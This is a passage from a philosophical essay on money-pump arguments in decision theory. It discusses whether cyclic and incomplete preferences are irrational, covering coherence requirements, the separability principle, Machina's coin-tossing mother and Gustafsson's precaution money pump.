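Grace admits in a note that calling incoherent states "preferences" may be misleading. They might only be rules for particular occasions, such as choosing X when the options are X and Y.

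### Preferences and measuring rods

Davidson, who helped to invent Mr. S., later doubted that anything could convince us that such a man exists. We never observe a preference by itself, so we attribute preferences and beliefs to people together, in whatever way makes the best sense of what they do and say. Each attitude gets its content from its place among the others. But we can't make sense of people unless we find them largely consistent. So if someone seems to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time, we should suspect our description of him.

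Davidson compared cyclic preferences to inconsistent measurements of length. If rod A seemed longer than rod B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, we couldn't assign them lengths. We would conclude that the test was faulty or that the rods weren't rigid.

He had also seen cycles fade in an experiment with Merrill Carlsmith. They asked people to choose between every pair in a small set of options, and then offered the same pairs again in later sessions. The options were too complex for anyone to remember their earlier choices, and nobody received anything until the end. The cycles gradually went away, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent. When Davidson assumed that people really preferred whichever option they chose more often over all the sessions, almost no cycles remained. (He couldn't find a theory to explain this, and gave up experimental psychology.)

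Davidson's argument doesn't explain what is wrong with Mr. S. If cyclic preferences are impossible, then he doesn't have any, and so he can't be at fault for having them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes sceptics who reject requirements of coherence on this ground, because a genuine requirement must be one that people can break. But Davidson's reasoning seems to support only the weaker claim that most of a person's attitudes must fit together. That leaves room for a cycle of preferences among three jobs if the person's other attitudes are coherent. We can still understand Mr. S. as someone who cares about rank until enough money is at stake.

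Gaps in preference disturb the pattern even less. We can easily understand a person who has no view about how an egg compares with an album, even though a strict analogy with length would count against gaps too, since any two rods are either equal in length or one is longer.

### A requirement of its own

Perhaps nothing deeper explains the fault, and rationality simply forbids certain combinations of attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarchist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree, without knowing anything about his circumstances, that he shouldn't hold both. They could say the same of any two beliefs related in this way. By contrast, the attitudes of Derek Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays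 may fit together perfectly, and if he is irrational, it is because he has no good reason for them. Philosophers call his kind of failing substantive irrationality and Ravi's kind structural irrationality.

According to the argument about Mr. S., rationality forbids combinations of attitudes that clash because of their form. Three strict preferences that run in a circle clash in this way, whatever they are about. So Mr. S. is irrational, and neither the head's retirement nor a firm plan makes any difference, because neither changes his preferences.

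This account also explains why the money pump gave Mr. S. no reason to drop one preference rather than another. Most defenders of the account think that the requirement applies to the whole combination. Someone who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly need not conclude that he can fly. He would do better to give up the belief that he is Superman. Similarly, Mr. S. can make his preferences coherent by giving up any of the three, and which one he should give up depends only on the merits of the jobs.

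We can't conclude that cyclic preferences clash just because they look inconsistent on paper. An author may believe every statement in her book and also sensibly believe that the book contains a mistake somewhere. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet many philosophers see nothing to criticize in them. Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *Coherence as Competence*, argues more generally that our sense of blatant irrationality matches the standard list of coherence requirements very imperfectly.

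By Worsnip's test in *What is (In)coherence?*, attitudes are incoherent together if anyone who has them all is disposed, when fully aware of them, to give up at least one, and if this disposition is part of what it is to have those attitudes. Most people would probably feel pressure to give up a preference if they saw their own cycle written down. But the person who trades volts for dollars might see the cycle clearly and keep it. Worsnip would then have to say that they don't really have all three preferences, or that they have a disposition to revise them that never shows. The first answer brings back the trouble with Davidson's view, and the second is hard to check. *What (in)coherence is not* (2022) adds that the test doesn't cover every combination of attitudes, and that it implies a single attitude can make an agent incoherent.

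Fullhart and Martinez, in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, suggest instead that attitudes are coherent when it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world. If a preference for A over B fits the world when A is better than B, then a cycle of preferences is incoherent as long as "better than" can't run in a circle. This seems the most natural explanation of what is wrong with Mr. S. But people who defend cycles because different features matter in different comparisons think that "better than" can run in a circle.

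Gaps pass both tests. The owner of the egg is under no pressure to give anything up, and has no attitude about the egg and the album that could fail to fit the world. *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* distinguishes requirements of consistency, which rule out certain combinations, from requirements of completeness, and one can accept the first kind and reject the second. A missing attitude can be a structural fault, as when you intend to go shopping, believe that you must get on your bike now, and don't intend to get on it. But in that case your other attitudes require the missing one, whereas the owner's preference for ten dollars over nine doesn't require a view about the album.

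Even if Mr. S. does violate a requirement of rationality, it may not follow that he has any reason to change. One could say that people need coherence to govern themselves or to be intelligible to others, but he governs himself well enough when he keeps to his plan, and we have no difficulty understanding him. One could also say that the requirement is itself a reason to comply, though critics find it fetishistic to value coherence for its own sake. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, believes that rationality requires various things of us but finds no satisfactory argument that this gives us a reason to do them.

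### Reasons without requirements

Some philosophers conclude that we can do without requirements of coherence. Kiesewetter, in *Review of Fitting Things Together*, contrasts the view that rationality is a matter of internal coherence with the view that it is a matter of responding to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Kiesewetter himself in the second camp, together with related ideas of Niko Kolodny's. Their argument runs as follows:

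1. What we ought to do is respond correctly to our reasons for each attitude.
2. Reasons can never support every attitude in an incoherent combination.
3. So anyone with an incoherent combination has at least one attitude without enough reason for it.
4. That failure is all that is wrong, and there is no further reason to be coherent.

On this view, the cycle, like the $25, is a symptom. If the jobs can be ranked on their merits, Mr. S. has misjudged at least one pair, even if he never meets the head. He should reconsider the jobs themselves. Changing his preferences just to make them coherent would miss the point, like changing a belief without looking at the evidence.

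This fits the way people deliberate, and it makes the question "why be coherent?" easy to answer, because nobody needs a further reason to do what they already have reason to do. The main difficulty is that reasons sometimes permit more than one attitude. Your reasons may allow you to go to the supermarket without requiring it, and so allow you to leave your bike where it is. If you intend to go, know that you need the bike, and don't intend to use it, you are incoherent, even though each attitude is permissible on its own.

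The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose someone could go to a conservatory, a farm or a medical school, and the lives are so different that reasons permit a preference either way between any two of them. Then the person can permissibly prefer the conservatory to the farm, the farm to the medical school, and the medical school to the conservatory. These preferences form a cycle, but the person has made no mistake about any pair. This is awkward for this view, because its case against cycles is weakest for the options where gaps are most plausible.

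Kiesewetter replies that people waste resources if they hold on to intentions they won't carry out, but the lucky Mr. S. never wastes any. Kolodny instead suggests that adopting an intention can itself change one's reasons. If preferences did the same, a person could acquire a reason to rank the conservatory above the medical school just by having ranked two other pairs. But it seems wrong that an arbitrary preference should give someone reasons for further preferences. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) conclude in *Which Reasons?* that structural rationality can't be a matter of responding to reasons of any kind, and cases like this one make that plausible.

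The owner of the egg is again not open to criticism, as long as reasons really favour neither option. If the egg turns out to be plastic and the owner still has no preference, they have missed a good reason. That mistake is about the egg, and it would be the same whatever their other preferences were.

| Account | Cycles | Gaps | Does it need a premise about forgone options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double valuation (Ramsey, Skyrms, Lewis) | A fault, if the values of swaps add up | No fault | No, if the agent values all the swaps at once; for swaps made in turn, their value must not depend on what the agent has given up |
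| No real preferences (Davidson) | Impossible, or possible only in a largely orderly mind | Possible, and no fault | No |
| Basic requirement (Broome, Worsnip) | A fault, if cycles really clash | No clash | No |
| Reasons only (Kolodny, Kiesewetter) | At least one preference lacks support, unless reasons permit each one | No fault where reasons favour neither option | No |
| Aims first (Sen) | Depends on the agent's aims | Depends on the agent's aims | No, though an agent may care about them |
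| Outcomes acceptable at the start (*Rational choice*) | No fault if at least two of three options would do | No fault if the agent avoids the dealer's trades | It counts them, since it compares the outcome with everything open at the start |

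## The premise that forgone options do not matter

Mr. S. pays $25 in the Upfront Money Pump because he expects to judge each later offer without regard to the ones he has refused. Philosophers call the principle that he should judge offers this way separability. Gustafsson states it for the choice nodes of a decision tree, which are marked by squares. He holds that whether it is rational to take an option at a node does not depend on any part of the tree that the agent can't reach from that node. Those parts include the options the agent has turned down and whatever would have followed if a coin had landed the other way.

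Separability is about which choices are rational, so an agent can comply with it while still paying attention to the past. The owner of the egg has no preference between the album and A−, so neither choice is irrational. Gustafsson accepts that the owner could make a habit of refusing A− after giving up A without violating separability. But separability rules out a requirement to have this habit, because the requirement would make accepting A− irrational for the owner but not for the second agent, who never had the egg.

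Mr. S. has less freedom, because he prefers C to A. If it would be irrational for a newcomer to turn down C when the only alternative is A, it is irrational for Mr. S. too, whatever he refused earlier.

### How much the premise demands

Gustafsson takes the principle from the philosopher Edward McClennen, who stated it to reject it. McClennen imagined an agent who chooses a plan afresh at every node. Separability requires the plans acceptable at a node to be the same ones that would be acceptable if the tree began there. In Jaffray's shorter version, from *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (1998), the best strategy in any part of the tree does not depend on the rest of the tree.

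*Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) studies a stricter condition. Suppose someone can have scones, or pass them up and then choose between cake and ice cream. They plan to pass up the scones and have ice cream. Their plan is "subtree perfect" if they would also choose ice cream had scones never been an option. If they would then choose cake or have no preference, it isn't. Unlike McClennen, Huntley and Troffaes have the agent settle on a whole plan at the start, and they assume that the agent will carry it out. Given this assumption, which economists call dynamic consistency, McClennen's separability is equivalent to subtree perfectness.

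The owner of the egg violates the stricter condition, subtree perfectness. At the start, the best plans are to keep A, or to trade it for the album and keep the album. But someone who faced only the second offer could choose either the album or A−, and only one of these choices is part of a best plan. Huntley and Troffaes prove that a rule for choosing plans is subtree perfect only if it comes from a complete and transitive ranking, so an argument for completeness that assumed subtree perfectness would be circular. Backward induction requires less than subtree perfectness. Every best plan must continue in a way that would be acceptable on its own, and the owner's two plans do.

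The economist Peter Hammond derived expected utility from an even stronger condition, called consequentialism. In Gustafsson's formulation, an agent at any node follows a plan exactly when it would choose that plan's result in a direct choice among the results of all the plans then available. The order of the offers therefore makes no difference. The department head's two series of offers to a foresighted Mr. S. had the same four possible results (A, A−, B and C), but he ended up with C in one and A− in the other. Hammond's condition rules this out, while separability allows it because he faced different remaining offers at each step.

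Many economists now use "consequentialism" in a much narrower sense, which Wakker (1999), in *Justifying Bayesianism by Dynamic Decision Principles*, calls forgone-event independence. For example, a dealer draws a card from a deck numbered 1 to 100, in which the first eleven cards are blue and the rest are red. If the card is red, you get nothing. If it is blue, you see its colour but not its number, and you choose between $10 million for sure and a gamble that pays $50 million unless the card is number 11. Forgone-event independence, which Wakker sums up as "Don't believe in ghosts," requires you to choose as you would if the deck had never contained any red cards.

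This principle covers chance events that didn't happen but not offers you refused, so it doesn't apply to Mr. S. or the owner of the egg. Wakker also distinguishes it from dynamic consistency, which here means that you should make the same choice whether you announce it a minute before the draw or a minute after. He cites two experiments in which people violated dynamic consistency more often than any of the other principles. Perhaps people naturally disregard the red cards once the dealer has drawn a blue one. The experiments are some evidence that the principle about forgone chance events is intuitive, but not that people disregard their own refusals as easily.

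| Principle | Refused options are irrelevant | Unrealised chances are irrelevant | Later choices must fit the best plan | Order of offers is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Forgone-event independence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Subtree perfectness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Hammond's consequentialism, as Gustafsson states it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

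Part of the appeal of these principles is practical. An agent that gives up separability can't solve the last choices first and work backwards. As Jaffray notes, it may have to compare whole strategies, and even a medium-sized decision tree may have too many to compute. Strictly speaking, the agent would also have to keep track of everything that might have happened in its life and didn't. These difficulties give us a reason to hope that separability is true, but they aren't evidence that it is.

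### What may still matter from the past

Separability allows agents to remember the past. The owner of the egg can remember the tenth dollar, but according to separability, that memory gives them no reason to refuse A−.

The past can still matter through its effects on the owner's present situation. The owner may have grown fonder of the album after spending an afternoon with it, promised a sister to keep it, or run short of money since the first trade. Separability allows the choice to depend on any of these. In Wakker's example, the film you saw yesterday can and should affect which film you want to see today. A film you meant to see but missed has had no such effect.

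Refused offers can also be informative. Someone who has turned down $300,000 for a house may sensibly hold out for a higher price than a neighbour who has had no offers would, because they know that someone was willing to pay that much. This reason doesn't apply in a money pump, where the agent knows every offer from the start and so learns nothing by refusing one.

If two agents have the same money, beliefs, tastes and obligations, and the same choices ahead of them, they can still differ in what was once possible for them. Separability requires us to judge their choices alike, so the mere fact that something was available, or might have happened, and didn't, cannot affect our judgment. Wakker concedes that this kind of comparison rests on a "somewhat circular" condition, that the past has changed nothing relevant. Applying the condition requires deciding what is relevant, which is what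 the dispute is about.

Unrealised chances do matter on at least one respectable theory, the classical theory of testing due to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether some quantity is zero or larger than zero. Her readings vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. If she rejects zero whenever a reading is above 1.65, she has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Now suppose the instrument has an even chance of failing, in which case it shows 0 and she rejects nothing. She can then lower her threshold to 1.28, which gives a 10% chance of a false alarm if the instrument works but still 5% overall. On the classical theory, she should use 1.28 even when the instrument turns out to have worked, because the error rates that count are those from before she knew whether it would fail.

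Wakker counts this against the theory. He observes that practicing researchers tend to look at their data first and ignore failures that didn't occur. It does seem odd that a working instrument should provide stronger evidence because it might have broken down.

Regret is harder to classify. If the owner would feel miserable every time they looked at the egg and thought of the lost dollar, that misery is a present effect and can count like any other. But a theorist can also make regret part of the rule for choosing, whatever the agent feels. Halpern and Leung (2015) study agents who minimise regret, which depends on the other options on the menu. They note that it is unclear whether the menu should include forgone opportunities, and they use a version that includes them to explain some common patterns of behaviour. So a precise theory of choice can take forgone options into account, and separability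 needs its own defence.

### Machina's mother

In *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, Wakker (1997) retells a story by the economist Mark Machina. A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she thinks tossing a coin is fairer than picking. She announces that Abigail will get the treat on heads and Benjamin on tails. The coin lands heads, and Benjamin suggests that she toss it again.

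He has a point. Before the toss, the mother preferred tossing a coin to giving the treat to Abigail. She has the same choices now, so if the first toss no longer matters, she should toss again. By the same reasoning she should toss a third time, and so on without end, so nobody would ever get the treat. In the story, she gives it to Abigail, and most parents would agree with her.

We can reconcile the mother's choice with separability by including in each outcome how Abigail gets the treat. The mother preferred not to pick Abigail herself, but she has nothing against giving her the treat after a fair toss. On this description, the toss has changed the mother's options.

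But it isn't obvious that the toss changed anything of the permitted kind. The children, the treat and the mother's tastes are the same as before. The toss matters to her because Benjamin might have won, and separability requires her to ignore what might have happened but didn't. It is also hard to show that she is being irrational. Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that dynamic consistency doesn't show preferences for fairness like hers to be irrational.

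Wakker sees her announcement as a commitment that comes from outside the decision problem, from fairness and her relations with the children, and he thinks the description of the problem should explicitly include such commitments. The announcement would then be the same kind of thing as a promise. One could object that even if she had tossed the coin alone in the kitchen, without announcing anything, it would still seem right to abide by the result.

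Wakker's wider argument in the same paper suggests a reply. Suppose the coin in the kitchen lands heads and she gives the treat to Benjamin, explaining that she would have given it to Abigail on tails. The opposite plan would have been just as fair. If all that matters is what she would have done on tails, she can justify giving the treat to either child by making a suitable claim about an outcome that didn't happen. Wakker thinks some readers will reject such "vacuous promises". For the toss to settle anything, she must have decided beforehand which child would get the treat on heads. Her justification therefore depends on a decision she actually made, as well as on the chance Benjamin actually had.

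Her case does little to support the owner of the egg. She can explain why the toss matters by saying that it was fair to Benjamin, but the owner cannot appeal to fairness, since nobody was treated more fairly because the egg once came with another dollar.

### Putting the past into the outcome

Still, the owner could try the same defence at the second offer, by saying that the dealer is offering "A− when I could have kept A" and that they prefer the album to that. Gustafsson considers this defence for cyclic preferences. Mr. S. prefers A− to B, but he could also prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A", in which case he would refuse to pay the $25.

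Neither of them violates separability by choosing this way, because they consider only outcomes they can still reach. But the description of each outcome now includes how they got there. Only one of the two agents with the album could end up with "A− when they could have kept A", so they no longer face the same choice, and separability can't require us to treat them alike.

The trouble is that this move works for everyone. Label each of Mr. S.'s jobs with the alternative he had to it:

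- He prefers A-rather-than-B to B-rather-than-A.
- He prefers B-rather-than-C to C-rather-than-B.
- He prefers C-rather-than-A to A-rather-than-C.

There are now six outcomes instead of three, and none of them appears in more than one preference, so there is no cycle. Anyone can redescribe any set of choices in this way. Broome insisted on limits to redescription because without them every requirement of coherence would be empty.

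Broome's rule is that we should treat two outcomes as different exactly when it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson revises this slightly, so that we should treat them as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. The rules differ if some outcomes are so unlike that rationality requires a preferential gap between them. Broome's rule would then treat those outcomes as the same, since no preference between them would be rational, while Gustafsson's would treat them as different. The rules agree about the mother, provided she may rationally care whether the children had a fair chance.

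Gustafsson's rule has a technical difficulty. If the coffee drinker should be indifferent between any two cups they can't tell apart, the rule would count one lump of sugar as the same outcome as two, and two as the same as three. One lump would then be the same outcome as three, although the drinker can taste that difference. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell the cups with one and two lumps apart indirectly, because only one of them tastes different from the cup with three. This answer seems adequate, but it means the rule can't be applied just by comparing two outcomes with each other.

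Money-pump arguments depend on whether one can rationally prefer having A−, a slightly worse version of A, when A was not available to having A− when one could have kept A. Gustafsson thinks one cannot, because he sees no reason for the owner to care about a sunk cost.

Mr. S. seems to have a better answer than the owner, since he still has A and has lost nothing when the head asks him for $25. Gustafsson replies that Mr. S. should regard A as already lost. Once he has refused to pay, nobody can pump him any more, so a dislike of being pumped won't affect his later choices, and he would accept B at the second offer. Since he can foresee this, he isn't really in a position to keep A.

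That reply works if Mr. S. minds only being pumped, but not if he minds ending up with anything worse than what he has turned down, because then he would refuse every offer and keep A. Gustafsson would have to fall back on his original question of why anyone should care about having turned down something better.

### Is this circular?

The defence of separability relies on a rule about outcomes, and that rule protects separability only if it is irrational to care about forgone options. People who reject separability are unlikely to grant this, so the argument seems to convince only those who already accept separability.

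The best reply is that the money pump is an argument about cycles and gaps, and people can judge whether forgone options matter without having a view about either. They can ask, for example, whether an egg with $9 is any worse because it once came with $10. Most people would probably say that it isn't, as long as the loss has no further effects. An argument that starts from this judgment isn't circular, though it can't be more convincing than the judgment.

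The reply also shifts some of the burden of explanation to the other side. The mother can say what would be wrong with another toss. If the owner of the egg can't say what is wrong with A−, except that A was once available, we have some reason to think that they are attending to the wrong thing. We can make such judgments case by case, without assuming that unrealised possibilities never matter.

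Gustafsson acknowledges, however, that his reply restricts what people may rationally prefer, and so departs from a purely formal approach to decision theory. The case against cyclic preferences then depends in part on a view about what is worth caring about, as it did with the traveller who feared looking cowardly.

It seems we can't show that people who care about forgone options do badly by their own lights. A person who really minds settling for less than they once refused gets what they want by refusing again, so to criticise them we have to criticise what they mind. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a similar argument about separability in another sense, a condition on preferences between gambles that is close to independence. It argues that if people's attitudes to gambles express something they value in its own right, we can't show that the choices these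 attitudes lead to are irrational.

One can also accept Gustafsson's judgment about outcomes and still reject separability. The owner could agree that the egg and $9 are worth as much to them as to someone who never had the tenth dollar, but still refuse the trade because a policy of refusing in this position keeps them from paying for nothing. The forgone option would then affect their choice without changing the value of any outcome.

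## Incomplete preferences and the argument that the first trade is the mistake

The owner trades the egg with $10 (A) to the dealer for the album (B), and then trades the album for the egg with $9 (A−). The owner loses a dollar, although neither trade goes against the owner's preferences.

A gap need not cause any trouble in a single choice. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, argue that when a small improvement fails to settle a comparison, this need not reveal a problem for rational choice. The owner's trouble comes from choosing twice. People who think that the two trades together are a mistake can put the blame in three places:

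- on the pair, although neither trade is irrational by itself
- on the second trade, since the owner has already given up something better than A−
- on the first trade, since it exposes the owner to a loss and can't lead to anything they prefer to A

Gustafsson holds that the first trade is the mistake, and he uses this claim to build a money pump that would take a dollar from anyone with a preferential gap. One could also deny that the owner made any mistake.

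### Coffee, tea and three principles

Yan (2022) defends that denial in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* with an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. You can't rank the taste of a cup of Sumatra Gold coffee against that of a cup of Pearl Jasmine tea, or even against that of a better, more fragrant jasmine. Three principles seem plausible for choices like this when there is no risk and only taste matters.

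- The money-pump principle: it is less rational to make a series of choices that you know will leave you with something worse than you could have had than to make a series without that known result.
- The sequence principle: if one series of choices is more rational than another, the difference must come from the individual choices in them.
- The availability principle: if one option is more rational to choose than another, some difference in value between the options now available must favour it.

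Yan proves that these can't all be true. Suppose Anna chooses an ordinary coffee over a fragrant jasmine tea, and the waiter then offers to swap the coffee for an ordinary, less fragrant jasmine tea. If she accepts, she will have a worse tea than the one she turned down, so the money-pump principle implies that keeping the coffee is more rational. Her earlier choice is the same whether or not she swaps, so the sequence principle implies that keeping the coffee must be more rational because of her present choice between ordinary coffee and ordinary tea. By the availability principle, something about those two drinks must then favour the coffee.

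Tom takes an ordinary jasmine instead of a better coffee, and the waiter offers to swap it for an ordinary coffee. The same reasoning shows that something about the two ordinary drinks must favour the jasmine over the coffee. But Anna and Tom are choosing between the same two drinks by the same standard, so at least one of the principles is false.

Anyone who calls a pair of choices irrational, but neither choice on its own, has to give up the sequence principle. Yan asks what Anna should then do when the waiter makes his offer. Accepting is fine as a single choice, but it would complete an irrational pair. If there is no overall verdict, she is left with conflicting answers, and such conflicts could be very common, since each choice completes many series, including the series of all the choices she has ever made. If the verdict on the single choice always takes priority, the verdict on the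 pair makes no difference to what she should do. If the verdict on the pair takes priority, it is irrational for her to accept because of a drink she can no longer have, which contradicts the availability principle.

Yan defends the availability principle by treating the lost jasmine as a sunk cost. In an example from David Ramsey Steele, Hillary has paid for half a canal. Whether she should finish it depends on the future costs and benefits of doing so, just as it would if the half-built canal were a natural feature of the landscape.

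Anna's choice seems easier to defend than throwing good money after bad, because keeping her coffee doesn't mean choosing the worse of two drinks. She would only be using the lost jasmine to break a tie, or something like one. Yan agrees that she may do this. If finishing the canal and abandoning it were equally good, Hillary could let her past spending decide, much as she could toss a coin. But she wouldn't have to, and swapping would be irrational for Anna only if she were required to let the lost jasmine decide.

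So Yan gives up the money-pump principle. Yan considers two parents who choose something for their child and agree completely about what would be good for her. One parent picks A or B. The other decides whether to keep it or swap it for a slightly worse version of the other option. Whatever one parent does, the other can't get the child anything they would prefer by choosing differently. Yan concludes that neither parent is less rational for their choice, even if the child ends up with a worse version of something she could have had. Yan also concludes that the same is true of one person choosing at two different times. Rabinowicz had already suggested that rationality in action is a local requirement rather than a global one.

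This comparison is better than the earlier one between a person with cyclic preferences and a married couple, because the parents want the same things. But I doubt criticism would be the wrong reaction to their result. If they knew what was coming, they could have agreed not to swap, and it would be natural to think they had been careless together. A single person could refuse the swap without anyone else's agreement. Yan also appeals to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. However, each prisoner gains something by the choice that leads to the bad result, while Anna doesn't prefer what she gets from the swap to her coffee.

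### Blaming the second trade

If the owner gave up the egg rationally, they presumably meant to keep the album, so perhaps rationality requires them to keep it. Philosophers use the term "forward induction" for reasoning that assumes earlier choices were rational. Game theorists normally apply it to other people, because an opponent's last move can help predict the next one. Gustafsson objects that the owner has nothing left to predict at the second offer, and that whether their first trade was rational doesn't affect which of the two remaining options they should take.

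One can also blame the second trade without forward induction, by holding that people should refuse any option worse than one they have already turned down. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* recommends such a policy. Under separability, the owner may follow the policy but is not irrational for breaking it.

### Blaming the first trade

Suppose the owner has made both trades and regrets the result. At the second offer they turned down the album, which they don't prefer to what they now have. At the first they turned down A, which they do prefer. So Gustafsson thinks that the first trade is the one to regret. (The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden had suggested that people can escape money pumps by avoiding choices they would regret. Gustafsson replies that this gives the owner no reason to refuse A− at the second offer, since that isn't the choice they would regret.)

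It is less clear what to say about an owner who trades the egg for the album and keeps it. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson held that the first trade was rational for this owner, and that it was irrational only for someone who went on to take A−. He now thinks that it is irrational for both. His argument goes like this:

1. An agent who knows what is coming and makes both trades violates a requirement of rationality.
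2. If an agent's preferences and beliefs are not irrational, but it makes a series of choices that violates a requirement of rationality, then at least one of those choices is irrational.
3. By separability, it is not irrational to take A− at the second offer.
4. So if an agent with no irrational preferences or beliefs were to make both trades, the first would be irrational.
5. Whether a choice, preference or belief is irrational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.
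6. So the first trade is irrational even if the agent then keeps the album.

Gustafsson calls step 2 the Principle of Rational Decomposition. The principle makes an exception for irrational preferences and beliefs because they may explain what went wrong even if each choice was sensible given them, as with Mr. S. and his cyclic preferences.

Step 5 is the Principle of Future-Choice Independence. It extends the verdict to the owner who keeps the album, and it rules out the suggestion that the owner's preferences or beliefs would become irrational just because the owner was going to take A−. The principle is compatible with backward induction, which depends on what agents expect to choose, even if they turn out to be wrong.

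Gustafsson derives a general rule of precaution from this argument. Suppose you can have X now or go on to a choice between Y and X−, a souring of X. If you know this, you prefer X to X−, and you don't prefer Y to X−, then rationality requires you to take X. For the rule to cover every such case, step 1 has to apply even when you never owned X. It must be irrational to turn down a free album and then pay for it, as well as to pay for an egg you could have kept.

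He also offers a broader rule, though he admits his argument for it is slightly less conclusive. The rule compares the results that two courses of action could have if you made no irrational choices later. Taking the first course is irrational if one of its possible results is worse, by your preferences, than a possible result of the second, and no possible result of the second is worse than any possible result of the first. The idea is that you shouldn't run a risk when you have nothing to gain by it.

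Under either rule, the owner should refuse the first of the dealer's two trades, because it could lead to A− and couldn't lead to anything they prefer to A.

### The Precaution Money Pump

The dealer can exploit this caution with a series of four offers. Let A−− be the egg with $8, and let B− be the album after a fee of $1. The gap is wide enough that the owner has no preference between the album and the egg with $10, $9 or $8, and none between A and B−. The owner knows all four offers in advance. Accepting any of them ends the dealings, and refusing all four leaves the owner with A.

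| Offer | If the owner accepts | If the owner refuses | Under the precaution rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: trade A for the album and pay $1 | B− | A | Neither choice is irrational |
| Third: trade A for the album | B | A or B− | The owner must accept |
| Second: pay $2 to be left alone | A−− | B | Neither choice is irrational |
| First: pay $1 to be left alone | A− | A−− or B | The owner must accept |

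The reasoning starts with the fourth offer, where the owner might choose either A or B−. At the third offer, accepting gets them the album without a fee. Refusing leads either to the album with a fee or to A, which they don't prefer to the album without a fee, so they must accept. At the second offer they are therefore in effect choosing between A−− and the album, and might choose either. At the first offer, paying leaves them with $9 and the egg. Refusing leads either to $8 and the egg or to the album, which they don't prefer to $9 and the egg. So they must pay, although they could have kept A for free.

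As in the Upfront Money Pump, Gustafsson can defend the payment without assuming that the owner would still trust themselves after an irrational choice. The same kind of proof shows in turn that the owner can't reach the fourth, third or second offer without choosing irrationally, so they must accept the first.

The rest of the argument is the same as it was for cycles. The precaution rule requires a payment that the Principle of Unexploitability forbids, so Gustafsson concludes that the owner's preferences are irrational. If the gap is robust enough, he can again extend the series so that it begins with a demand for a large sum.

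This is a forcing pump, but it differs from the one used against Mr. S. He could keep his job for free only by turning down C for A, against his preference. The owner can keep A by refusing all four offers, none of which would give them something they prefer. The owner's preferences force them to pay only if the precaution rule is also correct, so the argument against gaps depends on the argument for the rule.

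### Testing the steps

Rational decomposition sounds almost trivial, but a similar principle fails for choices made at the same time. Suppose you are going to add neither salt nor soy sauce to your soup. Adding either one would improve it, but adding both would ruin it. Gustafsson notes that such cases are not counterexamples to his principle, because it concerns choices made one after another. Once you have added the salt, adding the soy sauce is plainly a mistake. The owner's case is harder because, by separability, making the first trade doesn't turn the second into a mistake.

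Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample based on this feature. Suppose the owner is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts the album first, then A, then A−, while the other puts A first, then A−, then the album. The first trade is acceptable on the first ranking, and the second trade is acceptable on the second. But on both rankings, making both trades is worse than making neither. So the pair seems irrational although each trade is acceptable.

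Gustafsson replies that this justifies the first trade only for a myopic owner, who ignores the second offer. Rabinowicz then suggests adding that the owner is wrongly confident of keeping the album. Gustafsson answers this version with his general argument for decomposition, that a ban on making both trades could never guide the owner away from doing so if neither choice was irrational when they made it.

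The owner's confidence may also be reasonable. Suppose they have always kept what they had when they had no preference, and are certain that they will do so again. For them, trading the egg leads only to the album, so they seem to have nothing to guard against. Gustafsson answers that his argument does not depend on what the agent expects, so it should be just as convincing here. He suspects that this puzzles people because they think it would be irrational for the owner to break their habit, a view that would contradict separability.

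But the objection doesn't depend on that thought. The owner can accept that taking A− would be perfectly rational and still know that they won't take it, just as you may know that you won't order the fish although there is nothing wrong with it. Ulysses could rely on a prediction about his own later choice, and it seems arbitrary to deny this to the owner. If they do take A−, their prediction was reasonable but false, and their later choice wasn't irrational. It is difficult to find an irrational choice in this story, which counts against step 1 or step 2, though I think it would overstate the case to say it refutes both.

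Future-choice independence seems right. Whether it was sensible to buy flour depends on whether you had reason to expect to bake, not on whether you later baked. But the principle implies only that the first trade was rational for both the owner who keeps the album and the owner who takes A−, or irrational for both. Gustafsson starts with the owner who takes A− and concludes that both were irrational. One could just as well start with the owner who keeps the album, who lost nothing by swapping an egg for an album they like no less, and conclude that neither owner was irrational to make the first trade.

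His conclusion also fits poorly with the intuition behind Yan's money-pump principle. If only the first trade is irrational, the owner who keeps the album has made the same irrational choice as the owner who ends up a dollar poorer, and the second trade adds no further irrationality. Most people would probably say the owner who lost the dollar had done something sillier.

Another difficulty arises when every first choice carries a risk. Anna could lose out by taking the coffee and then swapping it for the ordinary jasmine, or by taking the fragrant jasmine and then swapping it for a slightly worse coffee, if the waiter offered one. Gustafsson describes a money pump with this structure and points out that precaution doesn't help against it. If we extended steps 1 to 6 to Anna's case, both of her first choices would be irrational. Someone who already objects to gaps could accept this, but anyone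 else has reason to suspect one of the steps. Gustafsson doesn't commit himself to the extension, because he states step 1 only for cases in which the agent could have had the better option straight away.

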